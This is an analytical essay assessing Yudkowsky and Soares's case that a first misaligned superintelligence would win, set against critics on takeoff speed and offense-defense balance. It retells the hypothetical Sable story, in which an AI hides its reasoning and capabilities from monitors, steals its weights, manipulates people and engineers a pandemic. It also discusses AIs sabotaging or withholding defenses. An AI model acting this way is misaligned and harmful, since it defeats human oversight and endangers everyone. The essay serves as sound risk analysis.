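# Yudkowsky and Soares on why the first misaligned superintelligence would win decisively

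## The argument: why a weak aligned AI could not stop a strong misaligned one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if the first AI far more capable than humanity did not share human aims, it would take control of the world and nobody could reverse the result. In their view, weaker AIs that do serve human aims could not defeat such a system once it existed or keep someone from building it.

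Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Soares is its president. They make the case in two main texts. Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", posted online in June 2022, consists of 43 numbered points for readers who already knew the debate ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of a human mind). Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is for the general public. MIRI staff assembled an online supplement to the book that addresses readers' questions chapter by chapter.

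The book uses "superintelligence" for an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. In the same passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a stronger machine, one smarter than humanity collectively. In the supplement, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives a third definition: any AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The treaty's wording makes the ability to win part of the definition, whereas the book's basic definition leaves it to be argued separately, because a machine that outdoes each individual human still faces eight billion of them, with their armies, companies and computers.

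An AI is aligned if its aims leave humans alive and in control of their future, and misaligned if they do not. In arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would win, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody has built one. Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is a separate dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction would follow. They write on page 7 that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim certainty. MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. There might be a small chance that a doctor could save the friend, but nobody would pause to mention it. Mowshowitz, who accepts most of the case, would put "probably"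 before "dies".

### From the first dangerous system to the pivotal act

Yudkowsky first argues that AI will not stall at the human level. His example, in item 1 of the essay, is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In about a day it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also draws on information theory, where one bit of evidence, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, can at best eliminate half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. People need far more data than that to reach a new idea, so a better reasoner has a lot of room to learn faster from less data.

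Go is an easy case for AI because the rules never change and a program can play millions of games at no risk. Research mathematics is much harder, and AI has now gone past what people had managed there too. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In both Go and mathematics, a machine can easily check whether it has succeeded, whereas feedback from laboratories, markets and wars is slower and harder to get. In item 1, Yudkowsky concludes only that nothing guarantees humans a comfortable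 amount of time to react, not that AI would master these areas instantly.

In item 3, Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but that above some level of capability a misaligned system kills everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He calls the first run of a system at that level the "first critical try". Systems that would qualify include one that can get online and pay a human to assemble what it needs, one that can handle people as if they were machinery, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The last of these could not beat the world on its own, but it would only have to build a successor that could, so the threshold is lower than one might expect.

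Part of item 3 is true by definition, since a "dangerous" level of AI means one at which misaligned operation would be fatal. The substantive claim is that AI will reach such a level, and that depends on what else is in the world by then. An AI that could have overrun the world of 2022 might fail in a world guarded by stronger, aligned AIs, and item 3 does not rule this out.

In item 4 of his essay, Yudkowsky argues that one careful builder is not enough. The chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building an AI that could destroy the world takes a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. He estimates that two years after the leading builder could destroy the world, five others could as well. If all the large builders held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped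 completely worldwide. He adds that, by historical standards, either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single try with unlimited time would threaten humanity, and he thinks humanity faces both a deadline and a single try.

Yudkowsky's figures can be laid out as a single timeline. In month 0, a careful company has the first AI that could destroy the world if misaligned. It understands the danger, so it leaves that system switched off and offers the public a weaker, harmless one. In month 6, a rival reaches the same level. Yudkowsky's stock example is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he considered openly dismissive of the danger. If someone stops that rival, an open-source group may reach that level around month 12. By month 24, five builders besides the first have the capability, some with much less money, and the number keeps growing. Nothing the careful company did in month 0 changed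 any of these dates. The six months and the two years are guesses, and Yudkowsky's essay contains no derivation of either.

The weak system is what Yudkowsky calls passively safe, meaning that it lacks the power to do great damage, whatever its aims. He points out in item 5 that a sponge is also passively safe, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky set out much of his vocabulary, compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if aligned and black if misaligned, and the other cards are harmless AIs. However many harmless AIs turn up, the dealing continues until an ace appears or some card stops the deal.

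A pivotal act could end this danger in humanity's favor. Item 6 uses the term for a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a world-destroying AI, and the leading builder has to carry it out with its own AI while it still has few rivals or none. Arbital defines the term more broadly, as any event that drastically raises the chance of a good long-term future. A rise from 50 to 51 percent would not count. In one of its examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed. The rival in the calendar above would take six months to catch up, and in that time each copy could do 5,000 years of work on the alignment problem. The copies would not stop the rival, but they might solve the problem before it caught up.

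Yudkowsky's example in the essay is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the graphics processors on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate it. Tiny machines hunting for chips all over the world would have to operate in a hopelessly complicated environment, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what people will discuss in public, and he wanted one that he could disown. He uses it to indicate how much power a real pivotal act would take, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, and suggests asking how a proposal would help to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says the usual answer is either that the system could not do anything so large or that it would not be easy to align.

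The remaining hope is that a modest AI could stop all other AI builders, and Yudkowsky argues against it in item 7. He reasons that if people could stop those builders by means they already understand, they could do so today without AI. They cannot, because the builders do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. The AI must therefore supply something its operators could not have worked out themselves, and an AI that can outdo humans at overcoming unwilling opponents is no longer weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of using GPT-4 to argue for scientific reasoning on Twitter. He grants that this would be cool, but it would not stop the next builder.

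Arbital adds a case that has since come close to reality: an AI so thoroughly sealed off that it can only produce machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It notes that nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that some theorem is provable. The same entry lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with a cure for cancer, among achievements that would not be pivotal. The November 2026 proof fits that classification, because it was a mathematical result of the first rank but left every AI developer as free to proceed as before.

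Still, item 7 is a claim that something does not exist, and it rests on a failed search and the reasoning about unwilling opponents. That reasoning applies only to one group acting alone against the rest. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes reaching the same end through many acts by many people and institutions. Critch concedes that this requires more coordination, but suggests it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. If the other builders or their governments can come to want a stop, nobody needs an AI that could overpower them.

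### The premises and where the weight falls

Set out in order, the argument of the essay is this:

1. AI can go far beyond human ability, possibly too fast for people to react (item 1).
2. Above some level of capability, one misaligned AI is enough for a decisive win: it gains lasting control of the world and no other side can reverse it (item 3).
3. Soon after one builder reaches that level, others do too, and restraint by some of them only delays this (item 4).
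4. A weak, safe AI does not stop the other builders (item 5).
5. The world therefore stays in danger until someone stops them all, which takes a pivotal act (item 6).
6. No passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act (item 7).
7. So whoever performs one with an AI must use a system strong enough to kill everyone, and must align it on the first try, before rivals catch up.

The argument rests mainly on three claims: rivals soon catch up, one misaligned system is enough, and only stopping other builders protects the world. An example that is not in the essay shows how these claims combine. Suppose six builders each run a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of having aligned it. If a single failure is fatal, humanity survives with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Making the first builder's success certain raises this only to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With twenty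 fallible builders, it would be about 12 percent. Yudkowsky would put each builder's chance far below 90 percent. Builders who share methods would also tend to succeed or fail together, so their chances are probably not independent. Still, the example helps explain why he thinks one safe project hardly matters if it lets the others continue.

Suppose an aligned AI from the first builder could defeat any later misaligned one. Survival would then depend only on whether the first builder's AI was aligned, and the probability of survival would be 90 percent instead of 53 percent.

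The argument has a gap because the careful company's AI need not be weak. In month 6, it could have had half a year longer to improve than the rival's. It is close to a truism that a weak aligned AI loses to a strong misaligned one. But to conclude that even a strong aligned AI could not protect the world without stopping the other builders, one has to assume either that an attacker beats a defender of equal or greater strength, or that the strong AIs would not remain opposed to one another.

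The essay implies that attack beats defense and that there is no balance, but it doesn't prove either as a general law. The first claim is implicit in items 3 to 6, where a latecomer with a small share of the world's computing power can destroy a world that already contains earlier AIs of the same capability. The second is implicit in items 34 and 35, where Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* studies the exact case at issue for the first claim, a hostile AI capable of takeover against an aligned AI of the same class. It finds that the advantage differs from domain to domain and that the overall balance remains uncertain. This doesn't support Yudkowsky's confidence, or confidence that defense would win, since the paper concludes that an existential threat is possible even after researchers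 have solved alignment.

### What the book keeps and what it changes

Yudkowsky and Soares keep nearly all of the first half of the argument in the book. In chapter 1, they deny that intelligence has a practical ceiling, according to *Humanity’s Special Power*, MIRI's supplement to that chapter. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write on page 161, and they add that anyone with a clever scheme for getting two shots has only one shot at making the scheme work. As in the essay, they argue that restraint by one company or one country is useless, because a superintelligence would not have merely regional effects. The presentation is new, with the story of a fictional AI named Sable in place of the essay's sketch of an attack with nanotechnology.

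Their proposed remedy has also changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky looked to a pivotal act by an aligned AI, though he had little hope that it would happen. He said he would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought the field was not on course to achieve even that. By 2025 he and Soares had given up on the plan. MIRI's *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* flatly rejects the idea that well-meaning builders should build superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to make such an AI do what its operators intend, so their good intentions make no difference.

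In 2023 Yudkowsky's essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, called for shutting down all large GPU clusters and training runs, and for a limit on computing power that would be lowered over the years. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. It made public communication and policy its top priority.

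Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt. Governments would move the computing power that can train or run more powerful AIs to places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody can calculate how many chips would be fatal, so they suggest a low limit. It would be illegal to privately own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. It would also be illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. MIRI's draft treaty doubles the chip limit to the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a leading Nvidia processor, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. MIRI's *Summary* condenses a longer model agreement that the institute's governance team published in November 2025.

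These provisions closely answer the essay. Item 4 said that restraint would only cause delay unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely, and treated such a halt as out of reach. The chip limits now address hardware, and the ban on publication addresses software. Item 7 assumed that the other builders do not want to be stopped. MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* disputes this. It argues that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but that one that understood the real odds would want the treaty for its own survival, just as nuclear states avoid wars that they expect to die in. The signatories would use force against a government that remained unconvinced, up to conventional strikes on a data center even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

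So the halt depends on persuading nearly every major power of a thesis that many experts reject. Mowshowitz is sympathetic but does not yet endorse a halt. He wants governments to build the ability to agree on and enforce such a treaty in case they need it. Like the pivotal act, the halt is a way to stop every other builder, and both have to be so drastic because one misaligned superintelligence is supposed to be enough to win. If aligned AIs could contain an occasional misaligned one, a treaty could tolerate some cheating, and nobody would have to risk a nuclear war over a single data center.

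Critics and reviewers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares on three points. Some deny that attack would beat defense once the defenders have strong AI of their own. Others question whether the first superintelligence would have a large enough lead. The argument assumes that rivals are only months behind, so the first superintelligence would have to win before they catch up. That makes sense only in a fast takeoff, a rise to far above human level so quick that nobody can adjust. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, thinks a slower rise is more likely. The third dispute is about how other AIs would behave. They might defend humans, hold the strongest AI in check for their own reasons, or make a deal with it at humanity's expense.

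## Would attack beat defense?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could win from a very weak starting position. In item 2 of the 2022 essay, he writes that it would need only a moderately wide channel to the outside world to gain power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. In his usual example, an AI with internet access orders materials from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them into a crude microscopic factory, which then builds better machines. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what such a mind could do. He expects losing to it to be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

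In item 36, Yudkowsky adds that the losers might not understand how they lost. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the full design of an air conditioner still could not have said why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws nobody had yet discovered. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, and he expects a superintelligence to beat them in that domain by means they could not follow even while watching. The advantage depends on how much the weaker side has yet to discover, so he allows that a superintelligence might not beat a human at tic-tac-toe, which people already understand completely.

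In "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 that had to fight a modern army. Kraus (2025) quotes the passage in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would think faster, remember more, copy itself within minutes and use science that people do not have yet.

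The comparison assumes a lot, because a modern army has two centuries of industry behind it and a new AI would have none of its own. In the supplement's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could use ours. It could run on existing computers, take control of existing machines, and have today's robots build better robot factories. It would also have enough workers, because a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as the company has, whereas people take decades to raise and train. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that in August 2025 about 200,000 copies of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were running at any given time.

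Yudkowsky and Soares use biology as their example of unknown science in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Their proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, because evolution proceeds by small random changes and has trouble working with stiffer materials. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a very good engineer could do much better than biology. The existence of algae proves that self-copying microscopic factories are possible, but not that better ones could be invented quickly. That part of the argument depends on how fast a superintelligence could think. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could run at least 10,000 times faster than a human mind on existing hardware, which would fit 27 years of thinking into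 a day.

### The story of Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 illustrate these advantages with a story, which SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commercial study guide, retells in detail. A company called Galvanic tests its new model, Sable, on hard math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs. A person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts, according to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. During the run, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors cannot read. Sable also finds a way to influence its further training so that later copies will work together and hide what they can do.

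When corporate customers start using Sable, its copies smuggle out the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. Sable then secretly replaces Galvanic's next public model with one of its own design. Through that model it earns and steals money, befriends lonely people and gains influence over lobbyists and laboratories.

Within months, Sable's main concern is that someone else will build a competing AI. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It can't reach some military labs, whose networks have no outside connection, so it engineers a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity in six months, with especially heavy losses among AI researchers. The survivors depend on Sable's copies for treatment and on robots to replace the dead. It takes Sable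 three years from leaving Galvanic to understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself without losing its aims. It then becomes a superintelligence and develops molecular machinery in about a week, and humanity does not survive what it builds.

Sable has nearly won, then, before it becomes a superintelligence. This middle phase of the story is harder to defend than chapter 6, where the attacker is far beyond humanity from the start. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9. They consider that version entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the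 story follows one route among many, and that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book.

### Many routes or many steps

Simple arithmetic can favor either side, as two invented examples show. Suppose a defender must guard 100 independent routes to a takeover, and each defense has a 99 percent chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker probably gets through somewhere. Now suppose the attacker needs ten steps in a row to work, each with a 90 percent chance. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the attacker probably fails.

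Which example is closer to the truth depends partly on whether the attacker can try again. If it can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, each step works 99 percent of the time and the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If its first failure gives it away, the plan's chance of success stays at 35 percent, and the defenders learn what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable several ways to do almost everything. To steal its weights, for instance, it can use corporate spies, break in through a software flaw, or hide the data in ordinary file transfers. If one method fails, Sable can try another, as long as nobody notices the failure.

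Failures may also be linked. If all 100 defenses depend on the same software, they tend to hold or fail together. The chance that they all hold could then rise from 37 percent toward 99 percent, but a single flaw would open every route at once. The attacker's steps are probably linked too, since an AI capable of the hardest step can likely manage the rest. This raises its chance of completing them all from 35 percent toward 90 percent.

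A route that nobody has thought of is the hardest to put a number on. The 37 percent covers only the routes on the defender's list, and if the attacker finds another that has no defense, the defender loses. This is the point of item 36 and the reason Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if the details of Sable's plan turn out to be wrong. They compare the situation to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces. A weak player with enough extra pieces can beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with nearly all of them. The comparison works only if the AI can take pieces faster than people notice the losses.

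### Raising the obstacles

Kraus treats the Sable story as a chain of steps and argues that people could make most of them harder. Researchers could treat it as a warning when a model begins to think in a language they cannot read. AI companies could protect model weights better, and biological laboratories could tighten security. Cheap, fast language models could continuously check a more powerful AI's memory, outputs and emails for signs of a plot. In the ten-step example, lowering each step's chance of success from 90 to 80 percent would lower the whole plan's chance from 35 to 11 percent.

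Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they call the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity "one of the weakest points in the story". A company paranoid enough would see the warning signs and shut Sable down. They doubt that real companies will be so careful, and expect the most reckless ones to be worse than Galvanic. So the two sides largely agree that good precautions could stop the young Sable, but disagree about whether anyone will take them. The same precautions are less effective against a superintelligence, since they rely on people or weaker AIs recognizing a plot.

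Kraus also doubts that an AI could invent decisive weapons quickly, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the principle in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and illustrate it with a shopping trip that involves two hours of riding a horse to and from the store and one hour inside. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times faster. No car could make the trip more than three times faster.

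They reply that a clever shopper would also find ways to shorten the hour in the store, and an AI could likewise spend less time on experiments. It could find the answer in existing data, run many rough tests at once, or build equipment that experiments faster. It could also design a device that works whatever the answer to an open question. One of their examples is general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it, but careful thinkers could already tell that it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

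Another example is the Human Genome Project, which finished in thirteen years instead of fifteen after better equipment let scientists map most of the genome in the last two. That is good evidence that people can clear a bottleneck once they concentrate on it, but thirteen years is still far longer than a week. Relativity is also a favorable case, because a theory can be right before anyone builds anything with it, whereas a new kind of machine must work in every physical detail. Kraus grants that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares list could yield very large speedups, but he doubts that they would make self-copying microscopic factories easy to build, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

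### Defenders with AI of their own

In both the Sable story and Kraus's reply, the defenders are mostly people with present-day institutions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions that assumption in a July 2025 essay. The essay responds to a different story, "AI 2027", in which a misaligned AI takes over and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote "AI 2027", reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

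Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses don't improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

He considers three forms of attack. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission of an engineered disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. In computer security, he expects defense to win in the end, because developers can run a superhuman bug finder on their software before releasing it. To resist manipulation, people would have a loyal AI on their own devices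 that is nearly as clever as the one trying to persuade them.

Buterin thinks that a war fought with biological weapons would be terrible in any case, but that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that is already in a comfortable position. His argument requires that local authorities control their own physical security, that the attacker be unable to hack all of them at once, and that the attacker not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

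In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one misaligned coalition and would also be building the defenses. If a defense would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular plan of attack, but his scenario contains no such AI. He also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to face an army of robots from the world's largest economies.

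Tom Davidson, another researcher in the same discussion, thinks sabotage would be risky for the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI kept missing good ideas, the company would have evidence against it and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replies that people would argue about whether the omissions were sinister, just as they now argue about what AI companies leave undone, and would not agree in time to act. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, raised a related doubt by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the problem appeared. His point is more about human habits than technology. It gives a reason to doubt that defenses will arrive early by themselves, but doesn't show that they would fail.

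*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an aligned AI as strong as the attacker would still have to obey the law, while the attacker would not. A hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay its helpers with stolen money. An aligned AI that belongs to a company is not allowed to enter a stranger's server to chase it, and perhaps only an AI working for the police could do so. But the defender can openly use money, staff, public trust and the help of governments. Under the paper's "single domain theorem", the simplest form of the 100-routes example, the defender's strength in other fields is wasted if the attacker can win in one field that is enough for a takeover.

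Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) gives limited support to Buterin's view on computer security. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker while both are weak and the defender once both are strong.

A simplified example, not taken from Yudkowsky and Soares, shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so each flaw gives the attacker a way in with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance of at least one way in is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. If both sides find 1 percent of the flaws, this chance is just under 10 percent. If both find half, it rises to 94 percent. If both find 99 percent, it falls back to just under 10 percent, because the defender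 has found nearly all the flaws.

This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the number of flaws is limited, which may be true of a program but is doubtful for human minds or physics. The second is that both sides are equally good at finding them. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender finds only 50 percent, the attacker almost always has a way in.

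### Cyberattacks and defenses in 2026

Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence to cite, though none of the AIs involved was a superintelligence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Today's AIs can therefore get past the defenses of some real organizations, and test environments do not always contain them. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, so they provide little evidence about how long an AI could stay hidden, or keep what it had taken, once people were trying to remove it.

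The larger test of defense came in October, with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had gone unnoticed for years and could let an outsider take control of a server. OpenAI says that advanced AI found them before attackers did (Constantin 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). AI also helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs (Popular AI 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). The PHP developers released emergency fixes on October 21, and many operators took their sites offline as a precaution while they installed them.

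*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to October 17, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after them. Much of this activity was presumably probing. As of October 26, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. But many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP, and *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another serious flaw that was not getting an emergency fix.

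This is roughly what Buterin would predict for defenders who have AI as good as the attackers' and use it first. The delay came from people having to install the repairs on millions of machines. But the defenders also relied on the AI to report everything it found. A misaligned AI could have reported two flaws and kept a third for itself, and nobody without an equally good AI would have known.

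## Reviewers' main objection: would the first superintelligence be far ahead of its rivals?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well and got mixed reviews. It soon ranked eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in the UK, and Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expected it to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. The researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of it. The newsletter Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments fairly intuitive but the prose painful and too many of the assumptions unsupported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the book deeply flawed but thought much of it worth heeding.

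Marcus thinks the AI might win, but that its first attack could fail and people would then fight back. Mowshowitz replies that a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build such an AI. That is true, but the book makes a stronger claim. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would win. She thinks adults would be as helpless against it as small children who try to trick their parents without knowing what will give them away. But she doubts that a company could stumble into building a superintelligence overnight. She calls that possibility the weakest part of the book's argument, and other well-informed reviewers have similar doubts.

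### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares need a fast takeoff and barely defend one. She finds only two sentences about it in the book's introduction. She writes that AI has improved quickly, but along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time in that range. She argues that if progress stays continuous, humanity will get more than one try at alignment. Even "AI 2027", which she considers a relatively extreme scenario, has several competing AIs that become more capable and power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them in the act.

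Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends this answer in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost control. Harms says they wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In a passage Harms quotes, they also say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs around the world instead of one, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed.

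Harms compares Yudkowsky's "first critical try" to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt. Harms adds that continuous progress can still be fast. "AI 2027" extrapolates existing trends to an intelligence explosion. In his reading, the competing AIs in it matter mainly because competition makes everyone less careful.

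Collier conceded in a reply in the comments that she had stated the book's premise too strongly, but she still thinks the story needs a sharp break between Sable and earlier AIs. She points to the overnight run, in which Sable learns to improve itself and becomes unreadable to its monitors. Another commenter objected that the change comes from three engineering advances, about as many as separate one real generation of models from the next. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that Yudkowsky and Soares based the overnight run on OpenAI's o3, which had recently done much better than its predecessors on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

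Collier also questions whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but cannot defeat everyone on their own. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, including people who have AIs too.

In Bensinger's analogy, a general who receives one new soldier a day will still reach a first day on which he could stage a successful coup, and his good behavior until then proves little about what he will do. So there is still a first critical try even if AI progress is slow. But if ten generals each receive one soldier a day, the first who could overthrow the government might still lose to the other nine. Slow progress still leaves an untested general, but it removes the main reason to expect him to beat all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to argue that the other nine would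 join the coup or stand aside.

### What weaker AIs would do first

Christiano made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's essay two weeks after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that if someone magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, disaster would unfold much as Yudkowsky describes. But he argues that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and training weeds out any that hold back, so before an AI can build molecular machines, others will have done something slightly less impressive. By then, these weaker AIs will have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research. He also thinks aligned AIs could make the world safer without any pivotal act, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow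 explosively.

Christiano concedes, however, that a takeover could well be an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. He also expects AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable within years, possibly within months.

Even what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year. At that time, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, now gives a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance.

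The essay concludes that events since 2022 have favored Christiano's predictions over Yudkowsky's. As Christiano expected, developers trained AIs on many short tasks, and people worked closely with AIs on software and science. The essay finds no sharp jump in capability as of spring 2026, even though companies already used AI heavily in their own research. One commenter replied that danger may stay at zero for a long time and then rise steeply. Capability could grow by the same small amount every month, and each new model would seem harmless until one was dangerous. If so, the smooth record so far is weak evidence about what comes next. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual until AI can do research by itself, and then jump.

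So it matters how much AI can already contribute to AI research, and commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree. One says that AIs have already produced stronger published results in safety research than in research on making AI more capable. Many safety experiments need much less computing power, so the AIs can make more attempts. Another says that models are still not good at conceptual research. Developers get good work out of an AI much more easily when the solution is easy to check, and this commenter thinks alignment depends more on problems where it isn't. Christiano predicted that AI would help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. The results so far support him on problems where success is easy to measure, but Yudkowsky worries mainly about problems where it is hard to measure.

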